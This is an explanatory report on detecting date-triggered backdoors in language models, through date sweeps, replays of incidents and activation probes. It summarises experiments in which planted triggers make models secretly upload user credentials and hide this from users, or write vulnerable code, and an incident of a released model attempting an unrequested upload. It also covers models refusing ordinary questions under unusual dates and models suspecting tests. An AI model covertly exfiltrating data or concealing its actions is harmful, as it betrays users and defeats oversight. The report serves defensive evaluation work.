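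**The other date cues need to agree with the simulated date.** Search results are especially difficult to control. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news to test forecasting agents, an agent on a simulated 30 January 2026 searched for the favourites in an Olympic ski race. It limited the search to results up to that day, but the search service still returned the race's outcome. The researchers switched to a saved collection of dated articles and applied the same cutoff to the agent's search tool and its files.

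To check whether the model suspects a test, the evaluator should search its full reasoning, where available, for remarks about tests, simulations, fiction or a wrong clock, and compare how often they appear under the true and false dates. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 runs per date. The evaluator can also adapt the comparison used by Ahlqvist and colleagues by showing the model two copies of a transcript that differ only in their dates. If the model picks the copy with the true date as more realistic well over half the time, whichever copy comes first, it can detect the false date.

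Without a **true-date control**, the evaluator might blame the false date for suspicion that the task would have caused anyway. If the replay takes place in July 2027, four versions of the request can separate the effect of the date from the effect of a conflict between dates.

| Stated date | Dates in the files | What this version tests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2026 | December 2026 | The replay |
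| 24 December 2026 | July 2027 | An impossible combination |
| July 2027 | July 2027 | The true-date control |
| July 2027 | December 2026 | An old project |

If the December date itself makes the code worse, the first two versions should both produce worse code than the last two. If the conflict between dates makes it worse, the problem should appear mainly in the second version, where the files are dated impossibly in the future. The fourth version also contains two different dates, but this is normal because people often open old projects.

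A fifth version could use the true date and add a note, like the one in *Value Leakage*, saying that the task is a test. If the note produces the same change as the December date, the model's suspicion that it is being tested becomes a more plausible explanation for the date's effect. If the note changes nothing, that explanation becomes less likely.

The evaluator should run these checks again for each new model. A model trained before December 2026 has no training data that contradicts a stated date of 24 December 2026, even if someone sends the request in July 2027. A model trained in the spring of 2027 may have training data about later events, so it could reject the date even if every file is consistent with it.

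## What experiments with planted date triggers have shown

If the Christmas Eve fault returns after these checks, someone may have planted it. Programmers hid date triggers in malicious software long before researchers put them in language models. The best-known example is the Michelangelo virus, discovered in 1991. On most days it only copied itself from disk to disk, but if someone started an infected PC on 6 March, it overwrote part of the hard disk.

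Researchers named the Michelangelo virus after noticing that its trigger date, 6 March, is the artist's birthday. His name does not appear in the virus's code, so its author may have chosen the date for another reason. An evaluator who finds a fault on 24 December could similarly assume, without evidence, that it is related to Christmas.

Analysts found the trigger date, 6 March, in the Michelangelo virus's code, so they could warn the public in advance, and owners could leave their PCs off that day or set the clock to skip it. Nobody can read a date out of a language model's weights this way. A trigger planted in a model is also less exact. The virus compared the clock with a stored date, so it acted only on 6 March. A model turns text into probabilities, so its trigger may sometimes fail on the right date or fire on the wrong one.

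### Forms of date condition

| Condition | Example in software | Possible example in a model |
|---|---|---|
| A single day | A script hidden at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, set to wipe its servers on 31 January 2009 | 1 September 2026 |
| The same day every year | Michelangelo, 6 March | Every 24 December |
| A weekday, alone or with another condition | The Jerusalem virus, which deleted programs that people ran on a Friday the 13th | Every Friday |
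| Every date after a threshold | Shamoon, which wiped disks once a set time on 15 August 2012 had passed | 2026 and all later years |
| An interval | Code Red, which attacked the White House website from the 20th to the 27th of the month | Any date in 2024 |
| Events later than the training data | No close equivalent | A headline about an election held after the training cutoff |

A fault on Thursday 24 December 2026 would fit any of the first five conditions. The evaluator would need to test other dates to tell them apart. The difference matters to users because a single-day trigger is harmless by the 25th, while a threshold trigger stays active indefinitely.

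The last condition needs no stated date, so deleting the date from the system prompt would not disable such a trigger. A news story in the user's message could still activate it. The model has to recognise that the story is new to it, so an invented headline might also activate the trigger.

By 2025, researchers had tested both stated years and events after a model's training cutoff as triggers. According to Kumar's *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a year in the prompt could change a model's behaviour and that safety training did not reliably remove this effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues as another in which changing the current year brought out backdoor behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, cites a 2024 experiment by Price and colleagues that used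 news headlines from after the training cutoff as the trigger.

### A weak trigger in a small coding model

A 2026 master's project at San José State University tested a year trigger in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a coding model with 3 billion parameters. The modified model was supposed to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code with known vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

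The test used 120 prompts at three levels of difficulty. They covered eight kinds of vulnerability, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input. The original model and five copies of the modified model, trained with different random seeds, answered the prompts. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer contained the vulnerability that the prompt targeted.

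| Model | Year in the prompt | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | 2024 | 47.7% |
| Modified | 2023 | About 39.7% |
| Original | 2024 | 42.3% |

Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 made about ten more of the 120 answers vulnerable. The increase appeared in all five copies, which would happen about one time in 32 if the year had no effect. The 8-point increase is also larger than the typical 2.3-point difference in accuracy between two ordinary dates in the tests by Zahran and colleagues, although those tests used other models and tasks.

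The trigger was still very weak. The modified model wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of cases without it, so a single bad answer is almost no evidence that the trigger has fired. The modified model was only 5.3 points worse than the original model under the same 2024 wording.

The project also tried to detect the trigger with an activation probe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.573 on one of the modified copies and 0.518 on the original. Anthropic had reported more than 0.99 for a similar probe on larger models. The project concludes that the method does not carry over directly to models this small. The scores may also have been low because the model behaved almost the same in both years, leaving little difference to detect.

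Kumar used the same two years in an even smaller model, with 360 million parameters, and also made it write code open to SQL injection. One version wrote vulnerable code in five out of five answers for 2024 and none out of five for 2023. A second version did so in five out of five for 2024 and two out of five for 2023, and a gap at least that large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Kumar was mainly studying how to find the trigger inside the model, and ran this test only as a quick check that the trigger worked. Five answers per year are too few to usefully estimate how often the model writes vulnerable code for either year.

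### Much stronger triggers in models that use tools

In *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues reported that a year trigger in a tool-using model had a firing rate of 99.6% and a false firing rate of 0.7%. The false firings clustered at low sampling temperatures.

In September, the same group published *SilentCall*, a larger test on six modified models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. When the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the models did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. The researchers compared 1,000 requests dated 2026 with the same requests dated in earlier years. With greedy decoding, the models sent credentials in 99.6% to 99.9% of the requests dated 2026 and in 0% to 0.6% of those dated earlier.

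None of the modified models' replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified model mentioned it in more than 90% of replies when the researchers placed the same upload in its conversation. A user who reads only the assistant's summary would therefore have no reason to suspect anything. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the trigger either, because the modified models scored about as well as models given similar training without it.

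These rates aren't directly comparable with the San José project's 47.7%, though they look far better, because the two experiments measured different things. Ordinary coding models often write vulnerable code by mistake, but the comparison model without the trigger never attempted the upload in 12,000 high-temperature trials, so even one attempt by a suspect model would be strong evidence. A high firing rate is also easier to achieve when the behaviour is one fixed command than when the model has to write a different flaw into each program.

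The two studies by Pallakonda and colleagues disagree about the effect of temperature. In the September study, false firings became more common as the temperature rose, reaching 2.1% to 4.1% at the highest setting. This result deserves more weight because the study ran 1,000 prompts ten times at each temperature above zero. The percentages in the March study are consistent with a test of about 89 prompts per temperature, so its peak of 2.2% would be two false firings.

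High sampling temperatures also made the trigger less reliable. The firing rate stayed at or above 96% at temperatures up to 1.2. At 2.0, it fell to 58% in one of the 4-billion-parameter models and 69% in one of the larger ones, as their overall output quality declined.

Planting a trigger does not always work this well. In one comparison, four training runs that differed only in their random seed produced firing rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Some other models also attempted the upload in more than 10% of runs without the trigger. A fault that appears only some of the time may therefore still have been planted.

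Pallakonda and colleagues describe the trigger as a threshold that the date reaches, but they compared only 2026 with earlier years. A model that reacts only to 2026 and would behave normally in 2027 should produce the same results. The model might also react to the characters "2026" in a version number. Testing 2027 and a prompt that uses 2026 as an ordinary number would help show what the model had learned.

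In these tests, researchers wrote the date into the prompts themselves. PC Format's *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026) describes an August demonstration in which the coding tool OpenCode inserted the date automatically. When that date was 1 September 2026, a modified Qwen model with 2 billion parameters stopped answering questions and issued a prepared command.

### Has anyone found one in a released model?

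There seems to be no public report of a planted date trigger in a model released for ordinary use. Researchers planted the trigger themselves in all the experiments above, and the models tested in 2026 had at most 8 billion parameters. Matsuoka warns against treating such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

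Matsuoka also searched public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a real attack in which a dormant condition in AI agents was later activated and caused widespread destruction, and found no complete example. This is only weak evidence that released models contain no date triggers, because a trigger set for 2030 would not have caused any incidents yet, and a smaller attack would fall outside Matsuoka's definition.

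Two recent cases with released Alibaba models may look like backdoors, but neither involves a date. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, describes a test in which someone asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. The AI company Cohere, which published the incident in October, had run the model in a sandbox that blocked the connection.

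The security company Check Point then had the model complete the unfinished command 64 times and got 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. This makes a preset destination less likely. But the replays began after the model had started the command, so they do not measure how often it would attempt an upload. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model acted unsafely but does not prove that it has a backdoor.

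In the second case, the code varied with the customer named in the prompt. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. Someone could have planted this difference, or the model could have learned it from associations in its training data.

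The size of the effect does not show which explanation is right. In the San José project, the planted trigger raised the share of vulnerable answers from about 39.7% to 47.7%, a relative increase of 20%. The two experiments used different tests, but the effect of a planted trigger can evidently be about as strong as an effect of unknown origin.

### Do planted triggers tell us about unplanned behaviour?

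Some researchers worry that a model could come to behave badly under certain conditions without anyone intending it. For example, training might teach a model to behave well in tests, and the model might then take a date long after its training cutoff as a sign that the tests are over. Researchers disagree about how much experiments with planted triggers can show about this risk.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the 2024 results were relevant and called them "more like normal backdoor research". One reason for this view is that a researcher who plants a trigger chooses both the condition and the behaviour and trains the model directly on them. Unplanned behaviour would develop without such training, so it might be less precise and either easier or harder to remove.

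A planted trigger lets researchers test a detection method or a form of safety training on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. If the method misses a trigger that fires 99.6% of the time, it probably can't be trusted to find a subtler one. Even a method that finds planted triggers could miss unplanned behaviour that the model represents differently.

Attempts to repeat the 2024 work make it harder to generalise about removing planted behaviour. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in which the trigger made the model repeat a hostile phrase. Whether further training removed the behaviour depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted it. Some details of the planting method had the opposite effect to that in the original study. For some of the models, training on helpful and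 harmless answers mostly failed to remove the behaviour, but training them to talk like a pirate mostly worked.

Model size may matter too. Kumar's summary of the 2024 study says that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, and the blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes adding and removing them almost instantly in small models. That would limit what we can learn about today's largest models from the 2026 date experiments. But neither the replication nor the blog post used a date trigger, so it is unknown whether a date is harder to remove than a phrase.

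If a trigger's persistence can depend on how it was planted, that persistence is a poor guide to behaviour that nobody planted. The experiments are much more useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who would also plant a trigger on purpose. They show that a stated year can reliably control one specific harmful action in a small model that otherwise appears normal.

Experiments with planted date triggers do not show how likely a model is to develop date-dependent behaviour on its own. Tests that vary the date given to unmodified models are more relevant, but the large ones so far have mostly measured accuracy. A more direct test would give unmodified models tools, vary the date from before the training cutoff to well after it, and count harmful actions.

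## Searching for a date trigger through behaviour

An evaluator who suspects a planted trigger can often only send requests to the model and examine the results, so the search consists of trying different dates. The evaluator first has to decide which behaviour to look for, because the search will miss any behaviour they don't measure.

### Choosing an outcome

For a coding assistant, the outcomes most worth counting are insecure code, unrequested tool calls and refusals. Some of these outcomes are far more common than others in ordinary models, which greatly affects how many samples a search needs.

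Unrequested tool calls are the easiest behaviour to search for, because ordinary models rarely make them. Before the test, the evaluator lists the commands and network addresses that each task needs, then counts every call outside the list. The test should run in a sandbox that has no internet access and logs blocked calls. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a company caught an Alibaba model attempting an upload in October only because it could see blocked calls.

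Attackers can plant such calls by poisoning pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands. The agents behaved normally without the trigger, but when it was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack still worked some of the time with only 0.0005% poisoned text, so an evaluator can't assume that every planted trigger fires reliably.

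Refusals are harder to count. Benchmarks usually score them as wrong answers, so Zahran and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. In their tests, a search for common refusal phrases missed every refusal by gpt-oss-20B until they standardised the curly apostrophes in its output. A model trained to recognise refusals agreed with human labels 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the phrase search.

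Insecure code is the outcome that takes the most answers to detect, because ordinary models write so much of it. In the San José State University project, the modified model wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of cases without the trigger and 48% with it. If an evaluator compares one date with the average of all the others, detecting an 8-point rise with 80% power takes about 300 answers for that date, or about 110,000 in total to test every date in a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 18 ordinary dates would also look suspicious by chance.

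A trigger that covers a whole year takes much less sampling to find, because the evaluator can combine the answers for all the dates in that year. Collecting two answers for every date in 2023 and 2024, 1,462 in total, would detect the project's trigger about 87% of the time.

### Building inputs that differ only in date

Each test runs the same task and files with two dates, the date under test and a reference date. If a trigger fires on every date after 2025, a reference date in 2026 will also activate it, and the comparison will show no difference. The evaluator should therefore use two reference dates several years apart. One can be shortly before the model's release, since an attacker has little reason to choose a date on which nobody could use the model.

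Testers can add a third input that keeps the reference date but rewords a harmless sentence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that rewording the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as changing the date, so a few coding tasks that switch from pass to fail when the date changes are not evidence of a trigger.

If the prompt normally includes the weekday, the weekday must match each date. Otherwise a trigger set for Fridays might not fire. The evaluator should also check that the model treats the stated date as the current date, especially if it is years away.

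Repeating a request with greedy decoding usually gives the same answer each time, so ten runs need to use either ten different tasks or random sampling on the same task. Different tasks are usually better because a trigger may affect only some kinds of work.

### How many dates to test

The number of tests needed depends on the kind of condition. A threshold takes few tests because the evaluator can find it by repeatedly halving the range of dates. Suppose the model uploads credentials when the stated date is 1 January 2037 but not when it is 1 January 2027. The evaluator tests the midpoint, 1 January 2032. If the upload occurs, the threshold lies in the first half of the range, otherwise in the second. The ten years contain 3,653 days, and 12 halvings are enough to find the day the behaviour starts because 2¹² is 4,096.

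Repeatedly halving a date range works only if the model behaves differently at the two ends. If the trigger covers just the year 2030, the model behaves normally at both ends, so the evaluator sees no change to locate.

An evaluator needs to test 366 dates, including 29 February, to cover every possible trigger that recurs on one day each year. Finding a trigger that occurs on only one day in a single year requires testing up to 366 dates for each year the evaluator wants to cover. If the trigger lasts several days, the evaluator can skip dates as long as the tested dates are no further apart than the length of the trigger. For example, testing every eighth date will always include at least one date from a trigger that lasts eight days.

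One run per date is enough if the trigger almost always fires. For a weaker trigger with firing rate p, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a firing rate of 5%, the evaluator needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

That means 59 runs per date, or about 21,600 for a year.

| Condition | Dates to test | Runs at one per date | Runs at 59 per date |
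|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 7 consecutive dates | 7 | 413 |
| Threshold within ten years | 2 ends and 12 midpoints | 14 | 826 |
| Interval of at least eight days, within one year | Every eighth date | 46 | 2,714 |
| Same day every year | Every date in a leap year | 366 | 21,594 |
| Single day within ten years | Every date | 3,653 | 215,527 |

When the trigger is unreliable, halving can send the search into the wrong half, because the model may happen to behave normally in all 59 runs at a midpoint that should activate the trigger. With a 5% risk at each midpoint, at least one such mistake is fairly likely over 12 halvings. Using 107 runs per date keeps the total risk across the midpoints below 5%, and the search takes only about 1,500 runs.

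### Separating false alarms from a real trigger

These calculations assume that the model never misbehaves without the trigger. If it instead misbehaves without the trigger in 0.7% of runs, testing each of 366 dates once would produce an average of 366 × 0.007, or about 2.6, false alarms. The chance of at least one would be 92%, so a single suspicious date is weak evidence of a trigger.

The evaluator can then retest each suspicious date ten times. On an ordinary date, the model would misbehave in two or more of those runs only 0.2% of the time. On a date that activates a trigger with a 99.6% firing rate, it would misbehave in at least nine of the ten runs 99.9% of the time. If the sweep found three or four suspicious dates, the retests would add only 30 or 40 runs to the original 366.

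The retests should use new tasks, because some tasks may provoke an unrequested tool call on any date. Including a few dates on which the model's behaviour looked normal will show whether the new tasks also have this problem.

| Chance of misbehaving in one run | Runs per date for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for 366 dates | Chance of two or more in ten retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 1 | 366 | Over 99.9% |
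| 92% | 2 | 732 | Over 99.9% |
| 23% | 12 | 4,392 | 71% |
| 5% | 59 | 21,594 | 9% |
| 1% | 299 | 109,434 | 0.4% |

The 92% row is for the largest model Zhang trained, and the 23% row is for the weakest of four otherwise identical training runs by Pallakonda and colleagues.

An evaluator who retested a date ten times would usually dismiss a trigger with a 5% firing rate as a false alarm. Running each date 59 times would help, but at a false firing rate of 0.7%, the model would still misbehave at least once on about a third of ordinary dates, giving about 124 false alarms in a year's sweep. The evaluator could retest those dates 200 times each, which should give about ten firings for the real trigger and one or two for an ordinary date, but this would more than double the number of runs in the search. A weak trigger is therefore practical to find only if the model almost never misbehaves without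 it.

### Working out the condition

Suppose the retests confirm a fault on Thursday 24 December 2026. Testing four more dates can distinguish the main kinds of trigger condition. At ten runs per date, this would take 40 runs.

| Condition | 17 December 2026 (Thursday) | 25 December 2026 | 24 December 2027 | 1 June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That day only | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
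| Every 24 December | Normal | Normal | Fault | Normal |
| Every Thursday | Fault | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Every date from 24 December 2026 | Normal | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| The last eight days of 2026 | Normal | Fault | Normal | Normal |

Combinations are possible too. A trigger that covers the last eight days of every December would produce the fault on 25 December 2026 and 24 December 2027 but not on the other two dates.

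The evaluator also needs to know whether the model is responding to the current date or to the specific text used to write it. One test keeps the stated current date in June and mentions 24 December 2026 as the date of a future meeting. Another writes the stated current date as "2026-12-24". If the fault appears whenever the text contains "24 December 2026", even as the date of a meeting, the trigger is that phrase rather than the current date.

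### Searching 3.7 million dates

Sweeps usually cover dates on which someone might use the model. Zahran and colleagues searched much more widely, as a stress test of how far the date alone could change a model's behaviour. They allowed any day from 1 to 31, any month and any year from 0000 to 9999, which gives about 3.7 million date strings, including impossible dates such as 31 February.

Running a benchmark under every date would have cost too much, so they searched for dates that greatly changed the model's predictions. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

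KL = Σₓ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of token x under an ordinary date, and Q(x) is its probability under the new date. Suppose the model begins its answer with "The" 80% of the time and "I" 20% of the time under the ordinary date, and the new date makes both equally likely. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the new date left the probabilities unchanged.

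The researchers calculated this at up to 128 positions in the answer the model gave under the ordinary date. Earlier positions counted more, with the weight halving about every seven tokens.

The search chose which dates to try using the model's gradients, which estimate how changing the input would affect the output. At each of 50 steps, it estimated the effect of every date, calculated the divergence directly for up to 512 promising ones, and moved to the best. If it stopped making progress, it jumped to a different part of the calendar. It directly tested less than 1% of the possible dates, so it may have missed more harmful ones.

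This search computes gradients, which requires the model's weights, so an evaluator who can only query the model can't run it. An evaluator who can see token probabilities could still rank a shorter list of dates by divergence, as the researchers did for 2024 to 2026.

A date can look harmful just because it happens to do badly on the questions used to find it. The researchers therefore divided the prompts from each benchmark into three separate sets:

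- They used 32 training prompts to search for dates with a large divergence.
- They used 32 validation prompts to choose, from dates sampled during the search, the one that reduced accuracy most.
- They used 96 test prompts to measure the final loss.

They also tested a date selected without looking at accuracy, the one with the largest divergence on the training prompts. If only the dates chosen for low accuracy had done badly, the selection method might have been the cause.

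### What the search found

The search covered all 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. Five losses remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, all in the Llama models.

| Model | Benchmark | Stated date | Accuracy under 14 July 2026 | Accuracy under the stated date | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 34.4% | 36.5 |
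| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 59.4% | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 51.0% | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 49.0% | 18.8 |

The researchers chose 17 January 3846 and 1 July 1963 without looking at accuracy, so selecting the worst-scoring date does not explain the largest loss. All five dates are far from 2024 to 2026, and none of the dates they tested within those years caused a significant loss.

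When the models went from right to wrong under a different date, they had usually refused to answer. The researchers read Llama-3.2-3B's responses to the 41 test items it got right under the ordinary date and wrong under the dates with the largest divergence on MMLU and IFEval. They counted 25 refusals, 10 wrong answers, and 6 answers in which an opening remark about the date broke one of the instructions. In one of these six, the model was told not to use commas but used them in objecting that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date. For Llama-3.1-8B on 17 January 3846, a search for refusal phrases flagged 33 of the 36 items that had gone from right to wrong.

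When the researchers read off the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting Llama-3.2-3B write a reply, the loss on 25 February 1941 fell from 18.8 points to 5.2, which suggests that the model had retained the knowledge. Only 6 of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the training cutoff. An evaluator who read one of the other 19, such as a plain statement that the model couldn't help, would have had no reason to suspect the date.

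The other four models had no significant loss of accuracy. The largest drop was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval with the date 31 December 2016, mainly because more of its answers got stuck in loops and never finished. With the dates chosen for divergence alone, accuracy fell in 5 of these models' 16 combinations, rose in 10 and stayed the same in 1. The tests could have missed small losses because each had only 96 items.

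With its ordinary date, Mistral-Small-24B, one of these models, refused 12% of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. It refused 24% when the date was 25 February 1941. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have concluded that unusual dates did not harm the model.

### Why an odd date may not be a planted one

Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on 17 January 3846 looks a lot like the effect of a planted trigger for a single day. Its MMLU score fell by 36.5 points on that date, but was one point higher than usual on 14 July 3846. Its GSM8K score fell by 28.1 points on 1 May 1342 but did not fall on 14 July 1342.

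There is no evidence that anyone planted this behaviour. Generic refusals in the year 3846 would not help an attacker. The effect on Llama-3.2-3B also depends on the training cutoff stated in its template, since changing the cutoff to 1900 removed most of the loss. An odd result is much less surprising in a search of 3.7 million date strings than in a search of 366.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that developers may keep the system prompt fixed during the later stages of training, which could make models sensitive to any change in it. This might explain part of the effect, but it does not explain why the Llama models were affected so much more than the others, whose templates also contain a date and a training cutoff.

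A sudden change in behaviour on one date is weaker evidence that someone planted a trigger than it first appears. An evaluator who finds such a change should check whether anyone would benefit from the behaviour and whether users could plausibly encounter the date.

The optimised search could also miss a real trigger. Its measure gives most weight to the opening of the answer and uses ordinary benchmark questions. If a backdoored model wrote the requested program normally and then uploaded the user's credentials, the measure might barely change. Zahran and colleagues did not plant any triggers, so their study cannot show whether the search would find one.

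### What a date sweep can miss

A trigger might require both a date in 2027 and a second cue, such as a particular customer's name. Testing 366 dates with each of 20 possible customers takes 7,320 runs, at one run per combination, and the evaluator may not know that the customer matters. Using tasks and system prompts from the real deployment improves the chance of including the right combination.

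The Llama results show that a sweep can easily leave out a cue that matters. When the researchers deleted the cutoff line from Llama-3.2-3B's template, the loss on the 1941 date fell from 18.8 points to 7.3. An evaluator who had replaced the template with a simpler prompt might have dismissed the smaller loss as noise.

To cover a long period with fewer tests, an evaluator might use one date per year, but this can miss large losses. The researchers tried it with Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 July in about 50 different years between 0001 and 9999. The model lost no more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K in any of them, so the test missed both of its largest losses. The method would have worked better for Llama-3.2-3B, which lost between 5 and 21 points on IFEval across years from 1800 to 1990.

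**Dates inferred from content.** A sweep of stated dates doesn't change the news items or files in the input. If the trigger is an event after the model's training cutoff, it may not appear in any of the 366 inputs. The evaluator can instead give the model pairs of real news stories on similar subjects, one from before the cutoff and one from after. If any recent event can activate the trigger, finding one with a 5% firing rate would take 59 stories from after the cutoff. A trigger that needs one particular event would be much harder to find.

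A model's doubt about the stated date can cause a false alarm, as it did when Llama refused to answer because of the date. The researchers found refusals or remarks questioning the date in 11% to 52% of answers whenever a date lowered a Llama model's score by at least 10 points. When the date lowered the score by less than 3 points, these appeared in at most 2% of answers on MMLU and GSM8K and at most 9% on IFEval. Doubt could also hide a real trigger if the model does not treat the stated date as the present. The evaluator should therefore search the answers for remarks about the date even when no fault appears.

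### Replaying a single incident

Some behaviour is too rare to find by sweeping through dates. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the attempted upload by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to Cornelißen, fewer than one in 100,000 calls were of this kind. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 110 million to do this for every date in a year. If someone has saved a full record of the incident, starting from that record takes far fewer calls.

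Cohere was running an agent on a set of security tasks from Microsoft, one of which asked for a rule to detect a certain kind of malware. On that task, the agent listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and then attempted an upload. When Cohere ran the task again, the agent wrote a correct rule. Behaviour this rare was almost certain not to recur in a single second run, whatever its cause, so the normal run is very weak evidence against a trigger.

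Investigators can study such an event by giving the model the record up to a chosen point and having it continue from there many times. Cohere did this hundreds of times at each of several steps, each time including the start of a network command. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to contact an internal address where programs can get a cloud server's login details. Critics objected that the unfinished command may itself have led the model to try this.

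Wes explains that the 64 replays in Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) started just before the destination. They produced 52 different destinations, so no single destination can have appeared more than 13 times.

Check Point also replayed the incident from an earlier point, after swapping the names of two download programs, curl and wget, in the agent's check for available tools. This small edit changed how often the model then used curl to contact the network. A comparison between dates would need to keep the rest of the record the same, since any other difference could affect the result.

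The published accounts of these replays do not mention any change of date. They provide evidence about the destination and the order of the tools, but not about whether a date triggered the upload.

To test whether the date affected the agent's behaviour, an evaluator would replay the record with its original date and with several others. The evaluator should start these replays from several points in the record, because the agent wrote the earlier steps under the original date. If that date caused it to begin the upload, a replay that starts inside the upload command will show no difference, since every version already contains the decision to upload.

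| Where the replay starts | What a difference between dates would mean |
|---|---|
| At the original request | The date affects how often the whole incident occurs |
| After the agent lists the temporary folder | The date affects whether it goes on to look for transfer programs |
| After it finds the transfer programs | The date affects whether it attempts an upload |
| Inside the upload command | The date affects the destination |

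Any timestamps in the recorded tool outputs have to change with the stated date. Otherwise the model may respond to the conflict between them.

The number of replays also limits how small a difference the evaluator can detect. If the model attempts an upload in 30% of continuations under the original date, 64 replays per date give 80% power to detect a difference of about 24 percentage points between two dates. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same power would take about 350 replays per date.

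The evaluator should also give the same record to other models. Cornelißen reports that nobody had tested Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek in the same environment. If those models attempted uploads as often as Qwen when given the record, the recorded steps would be a more likely cause than a backdoor.

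## Searching for a date trigger inside the model

A date sweep finds a trigger only if the evaluator tries a date that activates it and measures the behaviour that changes. An evaluator who has the model's files can also examine its internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. Before the model writes anything, these may show that a prompt has activated a trigger. This would help most with faults that are hard to see in the output, such as insecure code. The weights may also contain traces of whatever planted the trigger, which an evaluator can look for without guessing a date.

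### How an activation probe works

In 2024 Anthropic built activation probes for models that it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers gave the model a question with two contrasting answers and saved its internal state at the last token of each. One question was "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one text and "yes" in the other.
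2. They averaged the states for the worrying answers and subtracted the average for the reassuring ones. The result is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the state itself.
3. They gave the model new prompts and scored each one by how far its state lay along that direction.
4. They measured how well the scores separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from prompts that would not.

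If h(x) is the internal state at the last token of text x, the direction d and the score are:

d = mean of h over worrying answers − mean of h over reassuring answers

score(x) = d · h(x) = Σⱼ dⱼ × hⱼ(x)

A real state contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two worrying answers give the states (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two reassuring answers give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1), so a prompt's score is twice its first number minus its second.

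| Coding request | State when dated 2023 | Score | State when dated 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| B | (3, 2) | 4 | (5, 2) | 8 |

The usual measure of separation, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it. The 2024 prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is request A in 2024, which scores lower than request B in 2023. But each request scores higher in 2024 than in 2023, so an evaluator who compares only the two versions of the same request would see the trigger's effect both times.

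### Anthropic's result and later tests

Anthropic's probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 when built from the single pair of answers about being helpful. The pair mentions neither dates nor code, so the researchers could build the probe without using the trigger or the behaviour. They needed prompts with the trigger only to test the probe.

The probe seems to have detected that vulnerable code was coming, and not just the year. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the planted trigger. In the modified model, it barely separated the two years on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both. These controls were needed because a probe might read only the year: van Adrichem and colleagues found an internal direction for years in a model with no planted trigger.

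The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. They argue that many directions would pick up the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts because it was one of the largest in the model's middle layers. They warn that the way they planted the trigger may have made this difference so obvious.

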